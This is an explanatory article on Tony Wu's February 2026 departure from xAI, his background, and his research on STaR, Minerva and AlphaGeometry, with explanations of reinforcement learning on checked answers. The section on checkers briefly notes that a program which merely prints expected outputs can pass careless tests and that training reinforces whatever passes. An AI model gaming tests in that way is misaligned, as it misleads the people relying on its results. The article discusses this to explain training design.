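# Tony Wu's February 2026 resignation as head of xAI's reasoning work

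## Who Tony Wu is, what xAI was, and what a reasoning team does

Yuhuai (Tony) Wu is a machine learning researcher who co-founded xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, in 2023 and led its work on reasoning. He announced his resignation on 9 February 2026 on X, Musk's social network, a week after SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who had supervised Wu's doctorate, announced his own departure the next day. Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus* that, with both men gone, half of xAI's founding team had left.

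xAI makes Grok, a family of language models and the chatbot that runs on them. The company has changed its name twice since Wu left and now trades as SpaceX Super Intelligence. Accounts of his job there vary a little. Nolan describes him as the leader of the reasoning team. The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) gives him a wider brief, the company's foundation models (the large general-purpose models under its products) as well as reasoning, and adds that he reported directly to Musk.

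### From Toronto to xAI

Wu took his doctorate at the University of Toronto under Roger Grosse and Ba, according to his personal page, *Yuhuai(Tony) Wu*. He held a Google PhD Fellowship from 2017 to 2020, according to his own list of awards at the university. In *Scalable trust-region method for deep reinforcement learning using Kronecker-factored approximation* (2017), Wu, Mansimov and colleagues, including both supervisors, proposed a more efficient way to do reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more of it. They tried the method on Atari games and simulated robots. Wu's early work at Toronto had little to do with language.

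Wu interned at DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, from June 2018 to April 2019, according to an older news list he kept at the University of Toronto. He worked there on the strategy game StarCraft II, and he says he helped make AlphaStar, DeepMind's grandmaster-level StarCraft program. In a Chinese press profile, *杭州95后小伙，5亿买走硅谷城堡*, 鹭羽 (2026) writes that Wu was born in 1995 in Jiande, a part of Hangzhou, and that he also interned at OpenAI and Google. Wu's news list includes only the DeepMind internship, but the OpenAI one is at least plausible, since the code for the 2017 paper is in OpenAI's public repository.

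By the end of the doctorate he had turned to mathematics. On his page, he describes his main interest as building machines that can reason, starting with mathematics, and his aim as "an automated mathematician". He became a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford with Percy Liang and Jay McClelland, and a research scientist at Google in N2Formal, a group under Christian Szegedy. The two posts overlapped, according to his biography for a Cambridge talk, *Neural Sequence Models for Mathematical Reasoning*. During this period he worked on STaR and Minerva, two of the projects that established his reputation. A third, AlphaGeometry, appeared in *Nature* in 2024, after he had left for xAI.

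Four of the ten researchers who would start xAI with Wu had already been his co-authors. Ba and Szegedy wrote a 2021 paper with him on pre-training. Guodong Zhang wrote another with him that year, about teaching models to give answers that a verifier can check. Igor Babuschkin was a lead author on the AlphaStar paper, which Wu also co-wrote. Wu and Ba, who left xAI a day apart, had worked together on and off since at least 2017.

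### The company

Musk and Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023, according to *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023). That month, Musk also joined a public call for AI developers to pause training powerful models. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and a rival AI startup, told Metz and McBride that he looked "askance" at Musk doing both.

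xAI launched publicly on 12 July 2023 with a short web page, *Understand the Universe* (2023). Its stated goal was "to understand the true nature of the universe". The page named Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, as an adviser, and listed well-known results that team members had contributed to. Wu claims four of these among his works on the later version of his page, *Yuhuai(Tony) Wu*: AlphaStar, Minerva, Autoformalization (translating ordinary mathematical writing into a form that a computer can check) and the Memorizing Transformer.

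That goal was too broad to define anyone's daily work. Musk wanted a competitor to ChatGPT, and he also said that summer that he intended xAI to be better at mathematical reasoning than existing models. Semafor reported at the launch that a number of his recruits, including Szegedy and Wu, were excited about an AI that could reason about the hardest problems in mathematics. Two days later the team held a public audio chat on Twitter, which Dang and Hu (2023), in *Elon Musk says xAI will examine universe, work with Twitter and Tesla*, described as often meandering. Wu said in the chat that his dream was to "tackle the most difficult problems in mathematics with artificial intelligence". According to the transcript on Readwise, the colleague who spoke just before him argued for starting with high-level mathematics because it would show that an AI really understands things and because the skill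 would carry over to programming and physics.

The launch site listed twelve men. Beltran's *xAI org chart* (2023) gives most of their earlier jobs, many taken from LinkedIn profiles. Metz and McBride report Ba's, and The Next Web (2026) identifies Babuschkin as the chief engineer.

| Founder | Background |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX; led the team |
| Igor Babuschkin | DeepMind and OpenAI; xAI's chief engineer |
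| Jimmy Ba | Assistant professor at Toronto; co-author of the 2014 paper on Adam, a standard method for training neural networks |
| Yuhuai (Tony) Wu | Google research scientist |
| Christian Szegedy | Nearly 13 years at Google |
| Greg Yang | Mathematician; five years at Microsoft Research |
| Guodong Zhang | DeepMind research scientist; Toronto doctorate |
| Zihang Dai | Google research scientist |
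| Toby Pohlen | More than six years at Google DeepMind, as an engineer |
| Manuel Kroiss | Google and DeepMind |
| Kyle Kosic | Technical staff at OpenAI |
| Ross Nordeen | Technical program manager at Tesla |

Press counts of xAI's remaining co-founders differ by one because some writers include Musk and others don't. Nolan and The Decoder count twelve original co-founders, including Musk, so the six departures up to and including Ba's were exactly half. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, counts the eleven "not named Musk". Nine of those had left by mid-March 2026, leaving the two in the headline, or three with Musk.

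### What a reasoning model is

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The first and broadest stage of making one is pre-training, in which developers run enormous amounts of text through the model and adjust the weights so that it gives more probability to the token that came next. This rewards the model for predicting the text, whether or not that text is correct. Given the line "What is 47 + 38?", a model fresh from pre-training may answer it, or may continue with more questions, as if the line came from a worksheet.

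Pre-training is usually thought to give a model knowledge, but in *LIME* (2021), Wu, Rabe and colleagues, including Ba and Szegedy, suspected that it also teaches habits of inference. To test this, they pre-trained models on strings of meaningless symbols. Each example had a rule such as A\*A+B=C, a list of substitutions for the capital letters, and the string that results from making them. The model saw two of the three parts and had to produce the third. Two hours of this training on a single graphics processor raised accuracy from 20.4% to 26.9% on a test of filling in missing steps in formal proofs. The symbols carried no mathematical facts, so the gain had to come from something more like skill. The gain was modest, and the model still got nearly three-quarters of the steps wrong.

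Post-training covers the later stages, when developers turn the raw model into a useful one. They train it on examples of good answers, teach it to give replies that people prefer, and do most of the training in reasoning.

That training works on the model's chain of thought, or rationale, which is the series of intermediate steps it writes on the way to an answer. For 47 + 38, the chain might be "7 + 8 = 15, write 5 and carry 1; 4 + 3 + 1 = 8; the answer is 85". Writing the steps helps because the model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so it does more calculation when it writes a longer answer. Later steps can also use what earlier ones wrote down, such as the carried 1. In the abstract of his Cambridge talk, Wu wrote that reasoning often takes extended chains of thought, while the models of the time "mostly perform fast, intuitive pattern matching".

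A reasoning model is a language model whose developers have trained it to write out reasoning steps, often at great length, before it answers. Users could already get an ordinary model to write steps by putting a few worked examples before the question. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *STaR* that these examples helped, but that the results generally fell well short of those from models trained directly on a large set of answers. The obvious alternative was to train models on steps written by people, but paying people to write them for every interesting kind of problem costs too much.

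Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards avoids the expense of having people write out solutions, because it needs only problems and a program that can check answers. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) notes that the training set for STaR, an early relative of the method, contains only questions and final answers. The steps come from sampling the model and checking the answers it reaches.

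To return to 47 + 38, suppose the model is bad at sums. The training program runs it eight times on the problem, and the attempts differ because the model picks each token partly by chance. Two attempts reach 85, five omit the carry and reach 75, and one reaches 86. The checker, a line of code that compares the final number with 85, gives the two correct attempts a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. The program then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the rewarded attempts more probable, including those in the intermediate steps. Over many thousands of problems, the model comes to carry the 1 routinely, though nobody has shown it how.

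Zelikman and colleagues wrote the quantity that such training tries to raise as

$$J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\right]$$

where $y_i$ is the correct answer to problem $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's answer, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when they match and 0 when they do not. $J$ is therefore the number of problems the model can expect to get right. In this plain form the failed attempts simply drop out of the update. A common refinement subtracts the average reward of the group, which is 0.25 in the example. Each correct attempt then counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25, so the update also makes forgetting the carry less likely.

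The method's main weakness is that the checker examines only the last line. An attempt that runs "40 + 30 = 60, 7 + 8 = 25, 60 + 25 = 85" contains two errors that cancel, and it earns the full reward. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledged that they were assuming steps that lead to correct answers are better on the whole than steps that lead to wrong ones. That is surely true for sums, but it is less certain when there are few possible answers and a guess will often be right, as in a multiple-choice test.

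### What the head of a reasoning team decides

Most of the job follows from that loop, starting with the choice of problems. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. So the problems have to be near the limit of what the model can do, and that limit rises as the model improves. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, eight attempts have only about an 8% chance of including a success. In a similar case, Zelikman and colleagues' basic loop stopped improving once the model could solve no new problems in the training set. The mix of problems matters too, because a model that trains mostly on competition mathematics will improve mostly at that. The team also has to keep test problems out of the training set, or the test scores will be meaningless.

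A reasoning team also needs checkers. Comparing numbers is easy, although a program may fail to recognise 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer. A checker can run tests on computer code, and for formal proofs it can be Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Wu had experience of that kind of checking, having helped to build a tool whose proofs the maintainers of Lean's mathematical library accepted. Nothing comparable exists for legal advice or a good essay. A loose checker is arguably worse than none, because training reinforces whatever passes. For example, a program that just prints the expected outputs will pass a careless set of tests.

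The reward need not be 1 or 0. A team can give partial credit or penalize rambling. It can also have a second model grade the steps, which would catch the cancelling errors described above, but the grader makes mistakes of its own. A length penalty saves money on every question that users later ask, but if it is too heavy, it trains the model out of the long chains of reasoning that made it better.

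All of this work depends on computing power. One pass through 10,000 problems, with eight attempts at each and 2,000 tokens an attempt, takes 160 million tokens, and harder problems need longer attempts and more of them. For the problem the model solves once in a hundred attempts, going from eight attempts to 64 raises the chance of at least one success from 8% to about 47%, but takes eight times the computing power. Pre-training needs the same chips, so somebody has to divide them. If The Decoder's description of his job is right, Wu had a stake in both uses, and only Musk was above him to settle the division.

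## Wu's research before xAI: STaR, Minerva and AlphaGeometry

Wu made his name with three projects that faced the same problem. Books and websites contain plenty of answers and a fair number of polished solutions, but much less of the working that leads to them. In STaR, a model writes its own working and trains on the attempts that reach the right answer. The Minerva team at Google collected published mathematics and took care to preserve the formulas. For AlphaGeometry, a program generated millions of theorems and proved them.

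All the scores below are out of date. As of late 2026, AI systems prove conjectures that had been open for decades, and the school-level tests in these papers no longer distinguish the leading models.

### STaR: training a model on its own correct solutions

STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, dates from March 2022. Wu's credit on its paper is his strongest on any of the three projects. He is the second of four authors and, according to a footnote, contributed equally with the first, Eric Zelikman. Zelikman later worked at xAI too. The paper lists Wu's affiliations as Stanford and Google. The other two authors, Jesse Mu and Noah Goodman, were at Stanford.

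The method needs a pre-trained model, a large set of problems with answers but no working, and about ten worked examples. One round goes like this:

1. The program puts the worked examples in front of each problem, and the model writes a rationale and an answer.
2. The program compares the answer with the correct one and keeps the rationales that got there.
3. For each problem that the model got wrong, the program shows it the correct answer and asks for a rationale again. This is rationalization. If the new attempt ends at the correct answer, the program keeps it too, but deletes the hint.
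4. The program fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on everything it has kept.
5. The fine-tuned model makes the attempts in the next round, and the rounds continue until accuracy levels off.

In step 4, each round of training starts from the original pre-trained model. Zelikman and colleagues did this to avoid overfitting, in which a model picks up the quirks of a small training set. Improvements therefore carry over between rounds through the data, as a better model writes better rationales for training the next one.

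The paper illustrates rationalization with the question "Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?" and the options mouth, grocery cart, super market, fruit basket and fruit market. The model might first reason that grapes are a fruit and that people get fruit at a fruit market, so it picks "fruit market". The program discards this attempt and asks again with "grocery cart" marked as correct. This time the rationale starts from the requirement that the answer be a place where groceries go before checkout, and concludes that a cart makes the most sense. The program removes the mark and stores the question, rationale and answer as if the model had found them unaided. After fine-tuning, the model is a little more likely to start from what "checking out" implies rather than from the word "grapes". If it now answers correctly without the hint, the question passes at step 2.

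#### Why filtering amounts to a reward

STaR looks like ordinary fine-tuning with a filter in front, but it is close to reinforcement learning, and the mathematics is short. Recall that $J$ is the number of problems the model can expect to get right. For a single problem $x$ with correct answer $y$, that is the total probability $p_M(r, \hat{y} \mid x)$ that the model $M$ gives to the pairs of rationale $r$ and answer $\hat{y}$ that end in the correct answer:

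$$J = \sum_{r,\hat{y}} p_M(r, \hat{y} \mid x)\,\mathbb{1}(\hat{y} = y)$$

To raise $J$, training moves the weights along its gradient, the direction in which $J$ grows fastest. For any probability $p$, $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, so

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{r,\hat{y} \sim p_M}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y} = y)\,\nabla \log p_M(r, \hat{y} \mid x)\right]$$

This is an average over the model's own attempts, so a program can estimate it by sampling them. A wrong attempt is multiplied by 0 and adds nothing. A correct one contributes $\nabla \log p_M$, the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning on that text would push the weights. Discarding the wrong attempts and fine-tuning on the rest is therefore a policy gradient method, a kind of reinforcement learning that directly adjusts the probabilities of a model's actions, with a reward of 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one.

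Zelikman and colleagues call STaR an approximation to this. The formula uses random attempts, but STaR takes the single most probable continuation at each token. That makes the estimate steadier, but STaR never explores less likely routes. STaR also takes many training steps on one batch of rationales, although the model that wrote them has changed after the first step. Rationalization makes the approximation even looser, because those rationales come from a model that has seen the answer. They suggest treating them as "off-policy" data, meaning attempts from a different policy than the one in training. STaR doesn't weight each of these rationales by how likely the unaided model was to write it, as a strict version would.

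#### Results and limits

The experiments used GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion weights. To add numbers, the model wrote out each column and its carry. With only worked examples in the prompt, it got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round of training with rationalization raised that to 32%, and after 16 rounds it got 89.5% of sums of one to five digits right. A baseline trained on 10,000 sums without any working reached 76.3%. With rationalization, the model learned faster and improved on sums of several lengths together. Without it, the model did badly on sums of one length until it was good at sums one digit shorter.

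The other two tests were CommonsenseQA, which has five-option questions about everyday life, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

| System | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, example answers in the prompt | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| GPT-J, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
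| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |
| LaMDA (137 billion weights), worked examples in the prompt | 55.6% | – |
| GPT-3 (about 30 times GPT-J's size), fine-tuned on answers alone | 73.0% | – |

STaR is best remembered for its CommonsenseQA result, in which a small model caught up with GPT-3. People score 89% on the same test. The comparison somewhat favors STaR because the models differed in method as well as size: GPT-3 had been trained to answer without writing any reasoning.

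STaR did less well on GSM8K, where it nearly doubled the score of direct fine-tuning but still failed almost nine problems in ten. Rationalization supplied only 0.5% of the training problems, and the version that used it also ran for ten extra rounds, so the hints may not have caused any of the rise from 10.1% to 10.7%. Hints were probably more useful on CommonsenseQA because it is easy to write a plausible reason for "grocery cart" once you know it is the answer, while knowing that the answer to a word problem is 42 is little help in finding the five calculations that lead there.

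To assess the quality of STaR's rationales, Zelikman and colleagues had 20 crowdworkers rank explanations for questions that the model got right both before and after training. The workers were 30% more likely to rank STaR's explanation above the one from before training. They were also 74% more likely to prefer it to an explanation written by a person, but that mostly reflects the poor quality of the human explanations. One of these, "Rivers flow trough valleys", appears more than 400 times in the collection. The researchers warn against reading the result as evidence of human-level reasoning.

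Some rationales were bad. In one variant, the training data included examples with the hint left in, and the model learned that the hinted answer was always correct. One question asks where Billy might have been when he bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model generated a rationale about people waiting for flights at an airport, then answered "train station", which is the test's correct answer. A program that checks only the final answer would accept this rationale.

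The STaR paper reports several other limits. The model has to start above chance, and GPT-2, an older and smaller model, failed to improve even on addition. Yes-or-no questions work poorly because half of all guesses pass the filter. Turning an answer into a useful hint is also not always straightforward. The simplest way to get more training data is to let the model make several more random attempts at each problem, but when this was tried, more of the correct answers came from wrong reasoning, and on addition the written working became nonsense.

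### Minerva: better mathematical text and many votes

STaR can only draw out abilities that a model gained in pre-training, and GPT-J had evidently learned little mathematics. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) at Google Research worked on this problem in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* by training PaLM, Google's large general model, further on technical writing. They called the result Minerva.

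Wu had a smaller part in Minerva. The paper lists fourteen authors, marking four for leading and advising and five as equal contributors. Wu is eleventh and has neither mark, so the paper gives no reason to credit him with the idea or the direction of the work.

Minerva's training data contained 38.5 billion tokens of mathematics, 17.5 billion from web pages and 21 billion from scientific preprints. Programs that prepare web text for training tend to strip out the code that displays formulas, but Lewkowycz and colleagues picked pages whose formulas were in MathJax, a common format, and kept the notation intact. Minerva learned from this text just as in pre-training, with no reward for correct answers.

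The team also improved the model's results after training by having it write up to 256 solutions to each problem, grouping them by final answer and choosing the most common answer. This works because wrong solutions usually scatter across many different answers. Suppose a model reaches the right answer 30% of the time and any particular wrong answer at most 10% of the time. A single attempt will probably fail, but in 256 attempts the right answer gets about 77 votes and the most common wrong answer gets at most about 26. Voting fails when the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one, and more attempts then make failure more likely.

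MATH, the main test, is a set of 12,000 middle-school and high-school problems. The best published score before Minerva was 6.9%.

| Size (weights) | PaLM | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, a model more than sixty times its size, so on this test training on the right text mattered more than size. Size also helped, and the largest Minerva would probably have done better with more training, since it had trained on only 26 billion tokens of the mixture, against 164 billion for the smallest.

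The model might have seen the problems before, so Lewkowycz and colleagues searched the training pages for the 100 problems on which the middle-sized model's votes agreed most. They found none of them. They also changed the wording or numbers of twenty problems that the model had solved, and it did not do clearly better on the originals. Twenty is a small sample, but both checks suggest that the model was not relying on memorized problems.

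Even so, this was a school-level achievement. The middle-sized model scored 57% on Poland's national mathematics exam, the same as the national average for 2021, and the largest scored 65%. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) announced the system for Google that June in *Minerva*, where they wrote that language models still fell far short of people at quantitative reasoning.

#### Right answers, wrong steps

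As with STaR, the Minerva team could check final answers automatically but had no program to check the steps, so they checked by hand the middle-sized model's solutions to 100 randomly chosen MATH problems. Of the solutions with correct final answers, an estimated 8% used faulty or incomplete reasoning, rising to 30% at the hardest of the five difficulty levels. The samples were small, at twenty problems per level, but one would expect the rate to rise with difficulty.

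Some of Minerva's solutions reached the right answer through bad reasoning, so its reported score was slightly higher than its true one. If a model that made such errors as often as Minerva were trained in a loop like STaR's on its own "correct" solutions to the hardest problems, nearly a third of its training examples would contain bad reasoning.

The same experiments also showed how much there was to gain from such a loop. The middle-sized model found the right answer at least once in 256 attempts on 84.5% of MATH problems, and the team estimated the figure at above 68% after allowing for lucky answers. Voting got only 43.4%. So for roughly a quarter of the problems or more, the model could already write a sound solution, but too rarely for it to win a vote. Reinforcement learning on checked answers, which Minerva did not use, is good at making such rare successes common.

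### AlphaGeometry: a language model with a proof engine

In formal geometry, a computer can check every step of a proof, so a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning is rejected. But there are few human geometry proofs to learn from in a form that computers can read, and translating more takes experts a long time. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained their system without any human proofs.

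The AlphaGeometry paper came out in *Nature* on 17 January 2024, six months after xAI's launch. Wu is second of the five authors, after Trieu Trinh and before Quoc Le, He He and Thang Luong. The team trained its language model with Meliad, a software library Wu had co-written earlier at Google.

#### The deduction engine

AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine, which contains no neural network, starts with the facts of a problem and applies rules of the form "if these statements hold, so does this one". Each new fact may trigger more rules. The engine also keeps a table of equations about angles, ratios and distances, and solves them by elimination. For example, suppose it knows that $a - b = b - c$ and $d - c = a - d$, where the letters are positions along a line. The first equation gives $a + c = 2b$ and the second gives $a + c = 2d$, so $b = d$, meaning both points are the midpoint of the same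 segment. The engine alternates between rules and equations until it finds no new facts, which takes from a few seconds to a few minutes.

The engine can reason only about points already in the diagram, and hard geometry problems often need a new one. Suppose the goal is to prove that the angles at $B$ and $C$ are equal in a triangle with $AB = AC$. If the engine gets stuck, adding the midpoint $D$ of $BC$ lets it finish the proof. The sides of triangle $ABD$ then equal the corresponding sides of triangle $ACD$, so the triangles are congruent and the two angles are equal. Mathematicians call $D$ an auxiliary construction. There is no limit to the points one could add, so a program can't try them all, and earlier programs relied on rules of thumb that people had written.

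#### Theorems from random diagrams

AlphaGeometry learns from synthetic theorems which points to add. The team generated nearly a billion random sets of premises and let the engine deduce everything it could from each. For each deduced fact, the program traced back through the deductions to find the smallest set of premises it depended on, which gave a theorem and its proof.

Some of the premises describe points that the proof uses but the theorem doesn't mention. In one of the paper's examples, the engine deduces that the line $HA$ is perpendicular to $BC$, and the proof uses two points, $D$ and $E$, that aren't needed to draw either line. The program then moves $D$ and $E$ out of the statement and into the proof. A reader of the result sees a theorem about $HA$ and $BC$ whose solution begins by adding two new points, although both were in the original premises.

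After removing duplicates, the team had 100 million theorems, 9 million of them with auxiliary constructions. None of the theorems matched a problem in the olympiad test. The team trained a language model on all 100 million, then again on the 9 million with auxiliary constructions. The model had 151 million weights, making it thousands of times smaller than the largest Minerva model.

AlphaGeometry first runs its deduction engine on a new problem. If the engine runs out of deductions before reaching the goal, the language model proposes one new construction, and the engine tries again with the larger diagram. The system explores up to 512 search paths at once and adds at most 16 constructions along each. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, because the engine does all the deducing. This is a major advantage over STaR, in which the same model generates the ideas and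 carries out the steps.

#### Thirty olympiad problems

The test had 30 geometry problems set since 2000 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Most of the scores are in the *Nature* paper, but the gold medallists' average comes from DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGeometry* by Trinh and Luong (2024).

| Solver | Problems solved, of 30 |
|---|---|
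| GPT-4, writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Wu's method, the best earlier system | 10 |
| The symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with human-written rules of thumb | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average human gold medallist | 25.9 |

Wu's method is named after the mathematician Wen-tsün Wu, who published it in 1978, and is unrelated to Tony Wu. It turns a diagram into polynomial equations and solves the problem with algebra, without producing a proof that a person could follow.

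Much of AlphaGeometry's improvement came from its engine, which beat the previous best result without a neural network. Adding the language model solved 11 more problems, compared with 4 more from adding human rules of thumb. The model's training on geometry also mattered, since GPT-4's suggestions added only one problem.

The comparison with medallists is rough. Human contestants earn partial credit, converted to fractions of a problem, while the programs get all or nothing. The team could express only 75% of the olympiads' non-combinatorial geometry problems in the system's language and left out the rest. Geometry also makes up only about a third of an olympiad. AlphaGeometry solved both geometry problems in the 2000 and 2015 contests, and those solutions alone would have reached the bronze-medal threshold. The US team's coach, Evan Chen, recommended full marks for them and praised their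 use of angles and similar triangles "just as students do".

The baseline of 10 also turned out to be too low. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) re-examined the same 30 problems and found that Wu's method, the algebraic approach from 1978, solves 15. AlphaGeometry still solved ten more, but the figures in *Nature* had implied that it solved two and a half times as many. Two of the 15 were among the five problems AlphaGeometry had not solved, so the two systems together solve 27, more than the average gold medallist.

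Google continued developing AlphaGeometry without Wu. In July 2024 a second version, working with a prover for other kinds of mathematics, reached silver-medal standard at that year's olympiad, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), which does not list Wu as an author, reported that this version solved 84% of olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the original.

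### What lasted of STaR, and what it cost

AlphaGeometry is the most polished of the three systems, but it relies on a symbolic engine for its subject, and most subjects don't have one. STaR requires only problems with known answers and is much closer to what reasoning teams later did.

Zelikman and colleagues took inspiration for STaR from Expert Iteration, a 2017 method in which a fast "apprentice" program learns to imitate a slower, stronger "expert". They also discussed a paper, co-written by Babuschkin, that used a similar loop for formal proofs in Lean. STaR's contribution was to run such a loop on ordinary written reasoning, checking only the final answer.

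The basic cycle of attempting, checking and training is still in use. Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSTaR*, call it an integral part of training reasoning models and equate it with "rejection sampling fine-tuning", the name that many other researchers use. They find a STaR stage in DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, two Chinese reasoning models from 2025. Both models learned mainly by reinforcement learning, which left them with chains of thought that were too long, hard to read or switched between languages, and the STaR stage helped to correct these problems. Because the method has two names, it is hard to tell how much of this descends from Wu and Zelikman's paper and how much from other people having the same fairly natural idea.

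Several of STaR's details have fared worse, most clearly rationalization, its use of hints. Many later versions give no hints and instead sample more attempts at each problem, even though extra random attempts had backfired on GPT-J. Stronger base models may explain the change, since their random attempts are less likely to be nonsense. Koh and colleagues switched hints off for mathematics because they made the results meaningfully worse, which is not very surprising given how little hints helped on GSM8K in 2022.

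Restarting from the original model each round also looks like a mistake. Koh and colleagues compared it with continuing from the previous round's model, and continuing did better on all six of their main tests. On five, the gain was between 0.5 and 3.8 percentage points. On the sixth, a test of causal reasoning called CLadder, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 94.2%, which accounts for much of the large average gain they report.

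#### Wasted effort

STaR trains a model on the problems it gets right, so it keeps repeating problems the model can already solve. Koh and colleagues counted how often each problem in a set of science questions entered the training data over ten rounds, and found that easy problems appeared 10 to 13 times and hard ones once or twice. The imbalance persisted across the six datasets, where 91% of the problems in the most-trained quarter were still in that quarter three rounds later.

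All this means STaR uses a lot of computation for the accuracy it adds. On CommonsenseQA, Koh and colleagues' run of the original method used about 120 times as much computation as plain fine-tuning on the answers, and scored 72.2% against 71.8%. In 2022 the gap had been 12.5 points. The newer base model has half as many weights as GPT-J, but it does so well from the answers alone that STaR adds little. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, STaR used 16 times as much computation and did worse. It was worthwhile on the science questions, where it scored 71.6% against 61.4%, though it used 50 times as much computation.

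Their remedy is to record when the model last tried each problem and how often it succeeded, then favour the neglected and difficult ones. This version had the best score on all six tests, counting a tie, and used on average 59% less computation than its strongest rival. But the team had to limit this preference for hard problems while the model was weak. When they favoured hard problems from the start, the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning rose by 9% on average, and the CLadder score fell sharply. In Minerva's hand-checked solutions, too, luck and bad reasoning had accounted for more of the correct answers as the problems got harder.

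#### Do the bad steps wash out?

Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL-STaR* that, under certain conditions, faults in the reasoning STaR trains on fade away rather than build up. Their simplest case has two steps with two possible results at each, so a model that goes wrong twice ends up back at the right answer.

If the model gets each step right 60% of the time, it gets both steps right in 36% of its attempts and both wrong in 16%. The filter keeps both kinds, since the two errors cancel, so 36 of every 52 attempts it keeps, or 69%, are sound. A model that learns this mixture exactly will get each step right 69% of the time in the next round. The same calculation gives 84% for the round after that, and then 96%. Accuracy rises because two correct steps are more common than two errors that cancel, and the difference grows with each round of filtering.

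Whether the model improves depends heavily on its starting accuracy. At 50%, sound and unsound attempts are equally common, and accuracy never improves. At 40%, which is below what the theorem allows, accuracy falls to 31% and then 16% as the model learns to make two mistakes. This fits what happened to GPT-2, which was too weak to begin improving.

The proof assumes that each step depends only on the one before, that errors fall evenly over the wrong options, that the model fits its training data perfectly, and that there is no rationalization. The assumption about errors is the weakest, because real models make some mistakes more often than others. If a model has learned to argue for the airport and then answer "train station", its error isn't random, and the filter will keep rewarding it. The theorem therefore explains why STaR can tolerate some bad reasoning, but it doesn't guarantee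 that any particular flaw will disappear.

#### Overconfidence

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) argue in *EPICAR* that a model trained only on its successes becomes overconfident because it never sees an example of being wrong. They measure confidence as the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct. They group the answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were right. The average gap is the calibration error, where 0 is perfect and 0.25 means that confidence is off by an average of 25 percentage points. They trained six models with STaR on the MATH problems.

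| Model | Accuracy before and after STaR | Calibration error before and after STaR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3%, 3.5% | 0.841, 0.838 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6%, 7.4% | 0.376, 0.382 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3%, 13.5% | 0.496, 0.494 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4%, 38.2% | 0.101, 0.124 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7%, 43.2% | 0.093, 0.273 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9%, 49.5% | 0.196, 0.179 |

The paper describes substantial harm to calibration, but its results show this in only one model, Qwen-3-4B, which went from well calibrated to badly overconfident. The other models barely changed, and the largest Qwen model improved slightly. Even Qwen-3-4B's confidence became better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, although it was too high overall. The danger seems real but far from universal. The accuracy results are at least as discouraging, since two of the six models got worse at mathematics.

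Yeom and colleagues' fix is to keep each wrong attempt as an example to which the model should answer "no, this is not correct", while still training its reasoning only on the correct ones. This halved Qwen-3-4B's calibration error, to 0.137, at about the same accuracy. It increased the error in the smallest model of each family, perhaps because those models are too weak to judge their own work.

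#### From short rationales to long ones

Unlike STaR, reinforcement learning on checked answers makes failed attempts less probable. It also tends to produce much longer chains of thought, which is probably the biggest difference between Wu's 2022 method and the reasoning models that followed. STaR's rationales stayed close to the ten worked examples in the prompt. On GSM8K, more than half of them used exactly as many calculations as the human solution.

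*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* explains why finished solutions are poor training data for hard problems. Its example is a notorious question from the 2011 olympiad about a line that pivots from point to point like a windmill. The solution takes a few sentences and no advanced mathematics, yet only a handful of the 600 or so contestants found it. Those who did had experimented with diagrams, while many others followed standard approaches that led nowhere. The published solution shows none of this exploration, so a model that imitates published solutions doesn't learn to explore.

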